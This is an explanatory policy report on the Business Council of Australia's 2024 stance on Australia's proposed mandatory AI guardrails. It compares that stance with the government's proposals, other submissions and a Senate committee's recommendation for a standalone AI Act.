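# The Business Council of Australia's 2024 submission on mandatory AI guardrails

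## What the government proposed in September 2024

The Business Council of Australia (BCA) is a lobby group for the country's largest employers, and its members are the chief executives of leading companies. Bran Black, a former corporate lawyer and chief of staff to the premier of New South Wales, became the BCA's chief executive in September 2023 and led it in 2024, according to the council's biographical page, *Bran Black*. In 2024 the BCA made a submission on a federal government plan to impose ten binding duties, which the government called guardrails, on organisations that build or use high-risk artificial intelligence. The BCA urged caution and opposed the most far-reaching version of the plan, a new AI Act for the whole economy.

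### The path to the proposals paper

The plan grew out of a consultation that Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, opened in June 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. *Safe and responsible AI*, his announcement that month, presented a discussion paper that surveyed existing rules in Australia and overseas and looked for gaps. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals.

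The government published an interim response on 17 January 2024. *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, by the law firm Mallesons, reported that the government had found existing laws did not deal adequately with the risks of AI and would regulate instead of relying solely on voluntary commitments. The government had not yet decided whether to amend existing laws or take another approach. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic said the government would concentrate on high-risk settings, where harm could be difficult to reverse, and leave most low-risk uses largely alone. A temporary expert group then advised the department on options.

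The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), on 5 September 2024. In *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, Industry Minister Ed Husic (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment, until 5 pm on 4 October. Michael Noetel, a University of Queensland researcher whose survey work the department had cited, objected that this was too short and favoured well-funded technology companies over civil society. His comments appeared in Scimex's collection of expert reactions, *Government proposes mandatory rules for high risk AI*. By 17 October the government had nevertheless published 275 submissions, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). Husic would not predict whether the rules would arrive before the election due the following May, according to The Nightly's *Industry Minister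 Ed Husic flags crackdown on 'risky' artificial intelligence*.

### Why the government wanted new law

Australian businesses that build or use AI already had to obey privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination and corporations law, along with the rules of their own sectors. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources accepted that these laws could deal with some of the risks, and in some cases already did. Its objection was that they left gaps, of which submissions to the 2023 consultation had identified four:

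- Many statutes presume that a human being acts or decides, so it can be unclear whether the developer or the deployer of an AI system must answer for its output.
- People harmed by an opaque system may be unable to show that harm occurred, and regulators may have the same difficulty.
- Few rules reach the stage at which a developer trains a model.
- Some remedies are indirect or missing, and practical problems of proof stand in the way of others.

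The department also argued that most of the relevant laws apply after harm has occurred, while a faulty AI system can spread harm across the economy quickly. It therefore wanted preventive duties like those Australia already imposes on medicines and medical devices before they reach the market. It was also concerned that protection would be uneven, since one regulator may enforce a duty that has no equivalent in other sectors.

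The department showed more clearly that AI can cause harm than that Australian law was inadequate to deal with it. Its examples included a hiring program that Amazon scrapped because it favoured men, a wrongful arrest in the United States after a false facial match, and a fake audio recording that circulated just before an election in Slovakia. Many of the examples happened abroad, and the department did not identify which Australian law would have failed in each case. The government had only begun to check its existing laws more closely. The 2024–25 budget had set aside A$4.2 million to clarify and strengthen them, with health care, consumer and copyright law as priorities.

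In *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption*, Husic (2024) also cited a survey of 413 executives responsible for AI. Of these, 78 per cent believed that their organisations were using AI safely and responsibly, but the survey found this to be true in only 29 per cent of cases. On average, organisations had adopted 12 of the 38 practices that the survey counted as responsible. These results are good evidence that intentions alone do not produce careful practice. They do not settle whether the remedy is legislation or better guidance, and the government offered both.

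### What counted as high-risk AI

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed two categories of high-risk AI. One covered systems with known or foreseeable uses. An organisation would judge such a use by the risk of adverse effects on:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, including defamation and "similarly significant effects"
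- groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

It would then weigh how severe and how extensive those effects were likely to be. Software that scans CVs and decides whether candidates are suitable would be high-risk, because it can keep people out of work and discriminate between groups. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably would not be. The same technology could be high-risk in some uses but not others. For example, facial recognition could be high-risk when it helps decide who may use an essential service, but not when it unlocks a phone.

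The European Union and Canada had instead drawn up lists of high-risk uses. The department preferred principles because a list can include harmless applications and may become outdated, but it asked whether businesses would find a list clearer. It also asked whether Australia should ban some uses.

A bank's use of AI to assess home loans would very probably meet the test. The department mentioned access to finance when it explained the principle on legal effects, and credit is among the high-risk uses it collected from overseas. The European list covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so some of a bank's AI systems could meet the test while others do not.

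The other category was general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many purposes, either directly or after adaptation, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and the department reasoned that by the time a danger became visible, it might be too late to prevent harm. It therefore proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models.

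The proposal did not settle which general-purpose AI models the guardrails would cover. The department described the category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" models, but its definition contains no test of capability and would include modest models too. In its consultation questions, the department asked whether the guardrails should apply to all general-purpose models, and whether a scientific panel's advice or a threshold of computing power, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations, might be a better indicator of high risk. The choice mattered to ordinary companies as well as AI laboratories, because a business that builds a low-risk product on a general-purpose model needs to know whether the model brings duties with it.

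### The ten guardrails

The guardrails divide the work between developers, who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications, and deployers, who use an AI system to provide a product or service. If a bank buys its loan-assessment system, the bank is the deployer and its supplier is the developer, but a bank that builds its own is both. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources left open how much a deployer could modify a model before legally becoming a developer. It proposed the following split.

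| Guardrail | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish governance policies, roles and a compliance strategy; document staff training | Publish the same kind of process, including who oversees the system in use |
| 2. Risk management | Identify, assess and reduce risks before release | Follow the developer's instructions, manage the risks of the particular use and watch for new ones |
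| 3. Data governance | Check the quality and origin of training and test data, and store the data securely | Do the same for any data it adds |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test performance against suitable measures; probe general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities | Monitor the system in operation |
| 5. Human oversight | Build in the means for people to understand the system and intervene | Train the people who oversee it |
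| 6. Informing users | Make it possible to label AI-generated content, where technically feasible | Tell people when AI makes decisions about them or is interacting with them; make best efforts to label content |
| 7. Challenge | No separate duty | Set up a channel for complaints from people whom the system harms |
| 8. Supply-chain transparency | Explain the system's capabilities, limits and risks to deployers | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
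| 9. Records | Keep technical documents on design, data, training and testing | Keep records of deployment and use |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show compliance with the guardrails before deployment | Possibly repeat the assessment after retraining or other changes that affect compliance |

A loan applicant would benefit mainly from guardrails 6 and 7, which would require the bank to disclose that AI had informed the decision and give the applicant a way to contest it. Guardrail 10 was the most demanding for business because it would require a formal check before a finished system reached the market. The department had not decided who would carry out that check, but it mentioned developers themselves, third parties and government bodies, and acknowledged that qualified assessors might be scarce at first. It also recognised that record keeping could be a heavy burden on small firms and suggested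 that they might file less detailed documents. Only organisations training the most advanced general-purpose models with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to disclose those training runs to the government.

These proposals were not law, but businesses could immediately follow the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), released on the same day. It also contains ten guardrails, and the first nine closely match the proposed mandatory ones. The tenth asks organisations to engage with the people their systems affect, instead of requiring conformity assessment. The Standard also has a wider scope than the mandatory proposal. It is meant for every organisation in the AI supply chain, whatever the level of risk, though the first edition focused mainly on deployers.

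The Standard created no new legal obligations, even though much of its text tells organisations what they "must" do. Organisations remained subject to the general laws it lists, including directors' duties, privacy law and anti-discrimination law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources intended the Standard partly as practice for businesses, and told them it indicated what future legislation might look like. In October 2025 the department reworked it into a simpler *Guidance for AI Adoption*, with six practices instead of ten guardrails.

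### Three legal routes

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources separately set out three options for making the guardrails binding. They differ mainly in whom the law could cover and who would enforce it. The department did not work through how the options would apply to a bank, but its descriptions indicate what would change for one under each.

**Option 1 (existing laws)** would add the guardrails to existing statutes that lacked them. Each agency would review the laws it administers and propose amendments, and regulators could add guidance. The bank would keep dealing with its current regulators. It might notice little change because, as the department acknowledged, financial firms already have a range of obligations that support responsible use of AI. The company that sold the bank its loan model could fall outside the new duties, since many existing laws apply to those who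 use AI but not to those who develop it. An assessment before launch could be required only if the law governing the bank already allowed for duties of that kind. The department also warned that agencies might define terms differently or delay the work. A bank that used AI both to approve loans and to hire staff could then face two versions of the same guardrail.

**Option 2 (framework law)** would address inconsistent wording. Parliament would pass one law defining high-risk AI and the guardrails, but it would take effect only where other laws referred to it. For the bank, an amendment to lending law would apply the duties, and the existing regulator would enforce them with its existing penalties. The bank's loan and hiring systems would then generally share the same definitions, although agencies could depart from them for compelling reasons. The supplier's position might not improve, because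 the framework could cover only what the laws referring to it already covered.

**Option 3 (standalone AI Act)** would impose the duties directly on both the bank and its supplier. The supplier would have to complete a conformity assessment before the bank put the system to use. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce the guardrails where other regimes left gaps. To avoid regulating the bank twice for the same conduct, the department envisaged exemptions, following a Canadian bill, wherever a sector's own law met or exceeded the new standard. The bank might then stay largely under financial regulation while the AI regulator oversaw its supplier. If Parliament drafted the exemptions too narrowly, the bank would face overlapping duties and two regulators.

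The department did not name a preferred option, but its analysis leaned towards Option 3. It expected Option 1 to worsen existing gaps and inconsistencies, and thought that comprehensive pre-market duties might require parts of Option 2 or Option 3 in any case. It listed three drawbacks of Option 3: duplicated obligations, difficulty coordinating regulators, and the time and money needed to equip a regulator. It suggested that good legislative design could mitigate the first two. On the day of the release, Husic kept all three options open in *Press conference on AI guardrails policy* and said that the government would choose after the consultation. When asked whether companies that broke the rules would face fines, he left that to the consultation too.

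## What the Business Council argued, and how well its case holds

The BCA made its case in the press about six weeks after the consultation closed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Australian Financial Review* on 13 November, Cain (2024) reported that the council wanted regulators to regulate lightly and rely on existing rules as much as possible, because new ones could tie businesses up in red tape. "We're at a critical juncture," Bran Black told the newspaper, saying the government could adopt something closer to the European and Canadian model or a more flexible one.

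The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 300 submissions, and most submitters agreed to publication, according to its *Published responses* page. Searches did not find the text of the BCA's 2024 submission. The Business Council of Australia's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) is the fullest available account of the council's reasoning. It is a letter that Black sent to a state parliamentary inquiry in November 2023, with the council's whole August 2023 submission to the federal government attached. The council wrote the August submission in reply to the first discussion paper, before the government had drafted the ten guardrails, so some of its objections fit the 2024 plan better than others.

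The council did not oppose every binding rule. When the government released its interim response in January 2024, Black called it "the right balanced approach" (Business Council of Australia, *Bran Black interview with Deborah Knight, Money News, 2GB*, 2024). He spoke favourably of the minister's plan for guardrails in higher-risk areas, giving law enforcement and defence as examples, and of using existing laws wherever possible.

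### Existing laws and missing guidance

In 2023 the BCA argued that Australia already regulates AI through technology-neutral laws, and it used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or video, as its test case. It sorted the usual concerns into three groups:

- For biased or improperly sourced training data, it cited the Privacy Act and anti-discrimination law.
- For users who try to generate illegal material, it cited online safety law, work health and safety law and the criminal code.
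- For outputs that expose sensitive information or get facts wrong, it cited privacy, data security and consumer law.

The council concluded that existing laws addressed all of these problems, but that businesses and the public needed regulators to explain how those laws applied.

The list shows that many laws apply to AI, but a law may address only part of a problem. For example, the council itself noted that anti-discrimination law deals with biased data only where the bias concerns a protected attribute.

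Finance should be a favourable test for the council's case, since few industries have more rules. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates companies, financial services and consumer credit. Its submission, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), found that several guardrails would repeat duties ASIC already enforces. Licensed lenders must provide their services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", handle complaints to ASIC's standards and belong to an external complaints scheme. Company directors and licensees already have duties covering accountability and risk management. ASIC had also used its existing powers to review 23 licensees and more than 600 AI models they were using or developing.

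Even so, ASIC acknowledged "likely gaps and uncertainties" in existing law, particularly at the development stage, and supported binding guardrails that apply before harm occurs. It also warned that if many firms rely on similar models or the same data, each may judge its own system to be low-risk while together they make markets less stable. ASIC was unsure that the proposed test for high-risk AI would catch this risk either, so a new law would not necessarily close the gap.

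Other regulators gave the BCA more support on guidance. The Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) brings together the federal regulators for competition and consumer protection, media, online safety and privacy. Its members had worked since 2022 to clarify how existing rules apply to generative AI, and they expected that work to affect how any guardrails operated. They also wanted regulators to have better technical skills, a year after the BCA had pointed out regulators' lack of AI expertise. But guidance can only explain duties that already exist in law, so it cannot require a developer to test a model before release if no statute does.

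Daniel Angus, Christine Parker and 11 other academics were more critical than ASIC. They told the Department of Industry, Science and Resources in 2024 that Australia's laws and enforcement systems were "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Their main complaint, which the department shared, was that most laws apply only after harm has occurred. This is less true of finance, where, according to ASIC, licensees must already take preventive action to meet their general duty to customers. The case for new duties is therefore stronger for companies that develop AI models, which may hold no financial licence, than for banks that use them.

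The BCA had asked the government to carry out a gap analysis with industry and academic experts before adding any law. The 2024 proposals partly met this request, but they described gaps only in general terms.

### Whether one AI Act would overlap with other laws

The BCA thought a single AI Act was unlikely to be effective or efficient. It argued that different sectors use different technologies for different reasons, and that one statute for all of them would capture more than Parliament intended and conflict with existing laws.

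The regulators shared much of this concern. DP-REG expected an AI-specific Act to bring "significant practical challenges". It feared that a law written around one technology would become outdated as the technology changed, and that a separate AI regulator would duplicate other regulators' work, for instance by demanding transparency reports from digital platforms that already report to them. Consumers might also struggle to use such a regulator, because they may not know that a company relied on AI in a decision about them.

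ASIC gave an example of how two sets of rules could clash. The department proposed that companies make "best efforts" to tell people how they use AI, while financial services law flatly prohibits false or misleading statements. ASIC did not want the weaker standard to dilute the stricter one. It also expected a new regulator to make it harder for organisations to work out which rules applied to them and for consumers to seek redress.

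These regulators had an interest in the outcome, since an AI regulator might take over some of their work. Their submissions nevertheless show that opposing a standalone Act is different from preferring to leave the law largely as it is, two positions that the BCA tended to treat as one. DP-REG, which did not comment on the content of the guardrails, chose Option 2 (framework law). ASIC thought that Options 1 and 2 would both give regulators clear responsibilities, and that Option 2 was more likely to produce a consistent minimum standard. It also recognised that Option 3, the standalone Act, would probably close gaps in regulators' coverage of the AI supply chain. The Law Council of Australia had taken a similar middle position in its response to the 2023 discussion paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It wanted the government to expand current legislation and add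 targeted new laws where necessary, but not to pass a comprehensive AI Act.

Angus, Parker and their co-authors supported an AI Act, and their design answers some of the Council's argument about overlapping rules. Their Act would contain a common set of guardrails, with possible exemptions for heavily regulated sectors. Legal instruments would set the details, including which systems count as high-risk. The government could update these instruments without a new Act, though Parliament could still reject them. A central AI body, perhaps a temporary one, would keep the rules current. Someone would still have to decide whether a sector's own rules were strict enough to justify an exemption, and companies and regulators could disagree about that for years.

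### Safe uses in the high-risk category

The BCA accepted that the government should regulate AI according to risk, but it thought the draft categories in the 2023 discussion paper needed substantial revision. Its main example was automated vehicles, which the draft placed in the high-risk category. The council wrote that mining and farming businesses had run such vehicles safely on private roads for many years, often to keep workers out of dangerous places. If the required human intervention meant a person at the wheel, the rule would defeat the purpose of the vehicle. The council also questioned the duties in the lowest-risk category, which might require training or an explanation for people who play chess against a computer or use a spam filter.

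The chess example is not a problem for the 2024 plan, whose binding duties would not apply to most low-risk uses. The vehicles are a harder case, because a driverless mining truck can kill someone and so could still count as high-risk under the 2024 principles. The council cited no accident figures, and even a clean record would not make the truck low-risk, since it might show that the operator had controlled a serious risk well. Being high-risk would bring duties rather than a ban, and the 2024 guardrail on human oversight called for trained staff and a means of intervening but did not mention a driver in the cab. The example works better as an argument for exemptions. If safety law already requires a mine to test and supervise its trucks, a second set of paperwork would add cost without making anyone safer.

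ASIC, a regulator that favoured the guardrails, supported the BCA's underlying concern that businesses could not tell which systems the rules would cover. It found it unclear when a risk to someone's rights becomes a high risk, for example when an AI system contributes one significant part of a decision on creditworthiness but does not determine the outcome. ASIC thought the government probably meant to cover uses such as credit scoring, but could not be certain from the principles. It wanted more detailed criteria or guidance and cited the list of high-risk uses in Europe's AI law as an example of greater clarity, although the BCA had warned the government against copying that law.

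### Notices that people ignore

The 2023 discussion paper suggested that organisations should notify people when they use AI in ways that materially affect them. The BCA objected that, as AI spread, people would receive so many notices that they would dismiss them, as they dismiss the cookie notices that European privacy law brought to websites. It also asked how a notice would help anyone seek redress, since a flawed decision is flawed whether a person or a machine made it. It preferred to encourage businesses to publish their principles and governance arrangements for AI, as they do for modern slavery.

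Good evidence supports the first objection. According to ASIC, experience shows that people can ignore, overlook, misunderstand or misremember warnings, and that warnings sometimes do harm. ASIC still supported the aim of telling people about AI and treated disclosure as necessary but insufficient. The 2024 plan also reduced the number of notices by limiting them to high-risk AI, but its proposal to cover all general-purpose models could have restored many of them.

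The objection about redress is weaker. The Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* quotes the government's reply, from its interim response, that if an opaque system assesses job applications, people who suffer discrimination may have little ability to understand or question the result. A notice would tell rejected applicants that software was involved, which they may need to know before they can ask how it works or complain about it, but it would not explain the decision. A notice is therefore more useful alongside a channel for complaints, which the 2024 proposals included as a separate guardrail.

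The BCA later accepted more of the case for disclosure. Its *Submission to the OAIC Consultation on Guidance for Transparency in Automated Decision-Making* addresses guidance that the federal privacy regulator was preparing on a new duty to be open about automated decisions. Parliament created the duty in its 2024 amendments to the Privacy Act and set it to begin on 10 December 2026. The council supported the objective and described transparency as key to building trust. With the duty already in law, the council concentrated on how far it should reach.

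The council asked the regulator to focus on decisions with direct and material consequences, such as those on significant employment matters, credit, insurance, health care and housing. The department had used several of the same kinds of decision to illustrate high-risk AI. The council also wanted the guidance to protect trade secrets such as source code, and to distinguish software that supports a human decision-maker from software that makes or "materially determines" the decision. The 2024 guardrail would require a bank to tell a loan applicant about AI that merely informed its decision, whereas under the council's approach the bank might not have to mention a credit score if a loan officer gave it only modest weight.

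### The cost of European rules

The BCA warned against copying the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation in August 2023. Its argument relied heavily on experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. The BCA wrote that the GDPR had reduced innovation, competition and jobs, hurt smaller firms most, and brought citizens only marginal or short-lived benefits.

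Its source was *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (Johnson, 2022), a review of economists' findings about the law. Those findings support some of the council's claims better than others.

| BCA's claim about the GDPR | What Johnson's review found |
|---|---|
| It reduced competition and hurt smaller firms most | Well supported: several studies found greater harm to smaller firms, and the market for website technology vendors became more concentrated |
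| It reduced innovation | "Somewhat mixed": venture capital deals in EU technology firms fell by 26 per cent in one study, while another found a 30 per cent rise in patenting among IT service firms, though the estimate was imprecise |
| It cost jobs | Not established: the effect on employment was a question for future research |
| Its benefits were marginal or short-lived | Partly supported: websites cut their data sharing for only a few months, but EU firms also reduced the data they stored and processed on Microsoft's cloud service |

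On the last point, Johnson acknowledged that economists had perhaps neglected the benefits the law was meant to bring, which are hard to measure. A lack of measured benefits is therefore weak evidence that the benefits were small. The costs are uncertain too. Most of Europe came under the law at the same time, and many firms elsewhere had to comply, so researchers struggled to find unaffected firms for comparison. Enforcement also varied between countries, and many of the studies were still working papers.

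Even a firm finding about the GDPR would be only a rough guide to the effects of AI guardrails, because the GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, while the Australian plan covered high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The finding about small firms is probably the most relevant to Australia, because preparing documents and assessments has a fixed cost that a large company can absorb more easily.

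The BCA offered less evidence on the AI Act itself. It cited a December 2022 survey of the Act's expected effects, conducted before the EU had settled the text, and said that major businesses had decided against launching products in the EU, but named none. It weighed these drawbacks against Microsoft's forecast that generative AI could add between A$45 billion and A$115 billion to the Australian economy by 2030. Microsoft sells such systems, and the BCA did not estimate how much of the gain regulation would put at risk. The BCA conceded that well-designed laws can create certainty and trust, so the dispute is about how to design regulation rather than whether to regulate.

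### The council's conditions and alternatives

If the government did decide to make new rules, the BCA wanted them to be based on risk and to meet six conditions:

- The government should show a clear case for action, keep the rules proportionate and choose the greatest net benefit to society.
- The rules should address specific harms or outcomes, whatever the technology.
- They should deal with particular applications within each sector.
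- They should be flexible enough to adapt as technology changes.
- They should be consistent with rules elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific.
- They should not conflict with other legal requirements, including those on privacy and cyber security.

The council's suggested first step was to encourage organisations to disclose how they govern their use of AI. The first of the 2024 guardrails was similar but would have made disclosure compulsory for high-risk AI. The plan also took a risk-based approach, and its principles left room for new technology.

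One of the council's best arguments supports the last condition. To check whether a system treats people with a disability unfairly, a company may need data on who has a disability. The Privacy Act restricts the use of such sensitive information, and the government also wants businesses to hold less personal data in case hackers steal it. A duty to test for bias could conflict with a duty to protect privacy. The 2024 guardrails on data and testing would have raised the same problem. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the council's claim that guidance is the main thing missing. A regulator can explain how to comply with both duties if they are compatible, but if they conflict, Parliament may have to change one of them.

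Instead of an AI Act, the council proposed short-term taskforces of experts from regulators, industry and universities to write guidance for each sector. It suggested starting with the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices. According to the council, the regulator's guidance on software-based devices expressly left out AI. Such a taskforce could consider how to handle devices that keep changing after approval. The United States regulator was already consulting on letting manufacturers describe planned changes in advance, so that each change would not need a new assessment. Companies would bring knowledge that regulators lack, but they would also help interpret rules that bind them, and the council's list of participants did not include patients or consumer groups.

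The council also asked for regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments in which companies can test new products or services before offering them widely. It cited the OECD's view that sandboxes can attract investment to start-ups, bring products to market faster and improve regulation. A regulator could use a sandbox to find out which guardrails are workable for a new medical device or lending model. The general law would still govern products that companies release without sandbox testing.

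## Where the other submissions stood

Like most business groups, the BCA opposed a standalone AI Act. It wanted to rely more on existing laws than several other business groups did, as they accepted new binding duties for high-risk AI.

On 16 October 2024, Husic described overwhelming support for action on high-risk AI but division over the approach, Swan (2024) reported in *Time-Consuming and Costly*, an article in The Sydney Morning Herald. Husic was then preparing to release 256 of the more than 300 submissions. Swan wrote that human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions wanted an Act like the European Union's, while the big four banks and technology companies such as Atlassian did not. The Parliament of Australia later recorded that the government had described a similar split after its 2023 consultation. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing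 laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones.

Swan did not report how many submitters favoured each option. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because the submitters chose to take part and a submission might come from one person or from an association with thousands of members.

### Ten positions on the form of the law

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, gave its view in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The Tech Council of Australia, which represents companies such as Atlassian, Canva and Telstra, sent its members an early reaction, *TCA Summary*. The Australian Industry Group (Ai Group), an employers' association with many small firms among its members, replied in *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails*. The Australian Information Industry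 Association (AIIA), another technology group, wrote *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024). The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), which has more than 53,000 members, replied by letter on 4 October.

The bank ANZ and the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN), which represents phone and internet customers, both titled their submissions *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). CHOICE, a general consumer advocate, also responded on 4 October, as did the Australian Academy of Science with *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024). The Law Council of Australia, which speaks for the legal profession, summarised its position in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024).

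| Submitter | Preferred legal form | Main reason or emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity Commission | Option 1, or possibly Option 2 | Regulate outcomes, using laws that courts have already tested |
| ANZ | Option 1 | Financial regulation already covers many AI risks, or could |
| Tech Council | Options that use established regulators; no AI Act | A new regulator would be slow, costly and cut off from other agencies |
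| Ai Group | A blend of Options 1 and 2 | Consistent rules, with separate treatment for workplace law |
| AIIA | A narrow Option 2 | Fill specific gaps without rigid legislation |
| AICD | Option 2 | Option 1 would worsen inconsistencies, and an Act was premature |
| Law Council | Mandatory guardrails, but no comprehensive Act yet | The law must adapt as the technology changes |
| ACCAN | Option 3 | A default baseline for government and business, with sector rules as needed |
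| CHOICE | Option 3 | Consistent protection, without gaps between sectors |
| Academy of Science | Option 3 | An Act alongside national investment in AI capability |

### Binding rules without an AI Act

The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) is the clearest example of a business group that opposed the Act (Option 3) but supported binding guardrails. It agreed that AI uses that risk harming people need new regulation where existing laws leave a gap, and it broadly accepted the content of the guardrails. It rejected Option 3 only "at this early stage", because it wanted Australia to learn first from countries that develop more of the technology. It also rejected Option 1, the route closest to the BCA's approach, partly because amending every relevant law would take too long.

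Ai Group accepted most of the guardrails too, and proposed a certification program for organisations that complied with them. It worried most about the cost to small firms, and wanted grants, simpler paperwork and a phased start for them. It also objected that ongoing duties to monitor a system could tie a supplier and its customer together for longer than their contract would normally require. The Australian Payments Network, an industry body for payments companies, generally supported the proposed framework.

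These groups still wanted changes that could weaken the guardrails. The AICD pointed out that many Australian organisations use AI models from overseas and may be unable to get reliable information about how the developers trained and tested them. It suggested limiting some duties to a "best efforts" standard, based on information available without undue cost or effort. That would be fairer to a small company with no bargaining power, but the less a supplier disclosed, the less the deployer would have to do. Duties on the developer would address the problem more directly, if Australia could enforce them abroad.

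ANZ preferred to work through existing financial regulation, but it recognised this difficulty. The bank wrote that whichever route the government chose, the rules had to reach developers, who may not come under the same regulatory regimes as deployers. The department had warned that Option 1 might not reach them. ANZ's preference therefore makes more sense for regulating a bank's own conduct than for regulating the whole AI supply chain.

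ANZ objected most strongly to the test for high-risk AI. A fraud-detection system may decline a payment, which could count as a legal effect on the person who made it. A broad principle could therefore impose the full set of guardrails on software that protects customers. ANZ wanted a list of high-risk uses with explicit exclusions, as in the European Act. This was closer to European law than the department's approach, although ANZ opposed a European-style statute.

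Supporters of Option 2 also wanted quite different things from it. The AIIA wanted its framework to set principles and outcomes "rather than explicit legislation", with technical standards supplying the detail. It opposed compulsory audits by outside firms, arguing that auditors did not yet have agreed standards. It also wanted only systems that posed a clear and imminent threat of harm to count as high-risk. Read strictly, that test might exclude a program that unfairly rejects job applicants, one of the department's main examples. The AICD also chose Option 2, but the AIIA's version would probably bind far fewer companies.

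Business groups disagreed about general-purpose AI as well. Ai Group thought it understandable to treat such models as high-risk because their dangers are hard to foresee, but wanted clearer criteria. ANZ preferred to reserve stricter duties for the most capable models. The AIIA opposed putting every general-purpose model in the high-risk category, since some only run customer service chatbots or other low-risk tools.

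### The Productivity Commission's support for existing laws

The Productivity Commission, a public body, was the submitter closest to the BCA. It ruled out Option 3 and proposed that the government first ask whether existing rules already deal with a risk and, if they do not, consider clarifying or amending them. It said the government should consider new regulation only if that fails, and only where the benefits exceed the costs. The BCA had asked for much the same in 2023, when it called for a gap analysis and a test of net benefit.

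The Commission also wanted the government to compare AI with what people would otherwise use. For example, the government should judge a self-driving car against a competent human driver, because no road is free of accidents. A diagnostic tool in a remote town might make mistakes and still be better than having no specialist. This reasoning helps the BCA's case on driverless mining trucks, although a truck may still need testing to show that it is safer than a human driver.

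The comparison is harder to apply to general-purpose AI, whose uses are not known in advance. The Commission preferred to wait and deal with real risks as they emerged, because rules based on speculation could be ineffective or too broad. The department had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. The better approach depends on whether the government could still contain the harm after noticing it, which the Commission did not examine for the most capable models.

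The Commission had a good answer to the department's warning that busy regulators might neglect AI under Option 1. Governments set regulators' budgets and priorities, so they could fix that problem without a standalone Act. The Commission also argued that such an Act would bring its own uncertainty while courts worked out how to interpret it.

### Why others wanted an AI Act

Supporters of Option 3 thought amending laws one at a time would leave people with different rights in different markets. CHOICE was also concerned about new businesses that do not fit neatly into any regulated sector. It wanted an AI Commissioner with powers to make rules and seek penalties, and a digital ombudsman to take complaints from people who do not know which law a company has broken. The ombudsman would address one of the objections existing regulators had raised, that consumers may not know where to go.

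CHOICE and the AIIA disagreed about whether Parliament should pass a law for a specific technology. The AIIA warned that the reasoning behind an AI Act could also lead to a "Quantum Act". CHOICE pointed to Australia's existing specialised statutes for medicines, aviation, insurance and gene technology. Gene technology is the closest parallel, because the other three laws cover industries or products. But AI is used across far more of the economy than gene technology, so an AI Act would overlap with many more existing laws.

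CHOICE cited its own online survey of 1,058 households in early 2024 to show public demand for regulation. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that the government should require businesses to assess the risks of AI products before release, and 69 per cent wanted an independent assessment. The results support duties that apply before harm occurs, but they give little indication of which of the three options people would choose. The statements CHOICE reported did not mention costs.

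The think tank Per Capita also asked for an AI Act and a commissioner in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). Science & Technology Australia, an umbrella body for 138 scientific organisations, asked for an Act and an agency instead of a commissioner. Its submission also used the department's title, *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). Swan reported that the MEAA, the union for journalists and performers, told the department that only an economy-wide Act would deliver safe and responsible AI.

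Some submitters outside business did not want an Act. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the federal privacy regulator, broadly supported the guardrails but preferred Option 2 and opposed a separate AI regulator. The Law Council thought mandatory guardrails across the supply chain could reduce harm. It suggested limiting AI-specific laws to high-risk and general-purpose AI until there was enough evidence for a fuller review. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney took no position on the overall mix of general and AI-specific law.

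### The Senate committee's recommendation

In November 2024 the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence sided with the consumer groups. Its chair, Tony Sheldon, was from the governing Labor Party, and its deputy chair, David Shoebridge, was from the Greens. The first of the 13 recommendations in the committee's *Final report* (2024) was that the government legislate for high-risk AI along the lines of Option 3. The committee also wanted the definition of high-risk AI to combine general principles with a list of examples that included general-purpose models, and to clearly cover uses that affect people's rights at work.

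The committee explained its choice in the chapter *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*. It rejected Option 1 but saw merit in the other two. It feared that reforming one area of law at a time would let some protections "fall through the cracks", and that Parliament would have to keep updating many separate statutes as AI changed. It accepted that an Act could duplicate existing rules, but thought that wider coverage and consistency with other countries outweighed this. The argument from consistency was weaker than it seemed because, although the European Act was in force, Canada's bill was still before its parliament and Britain had only said it intended to introduce one.

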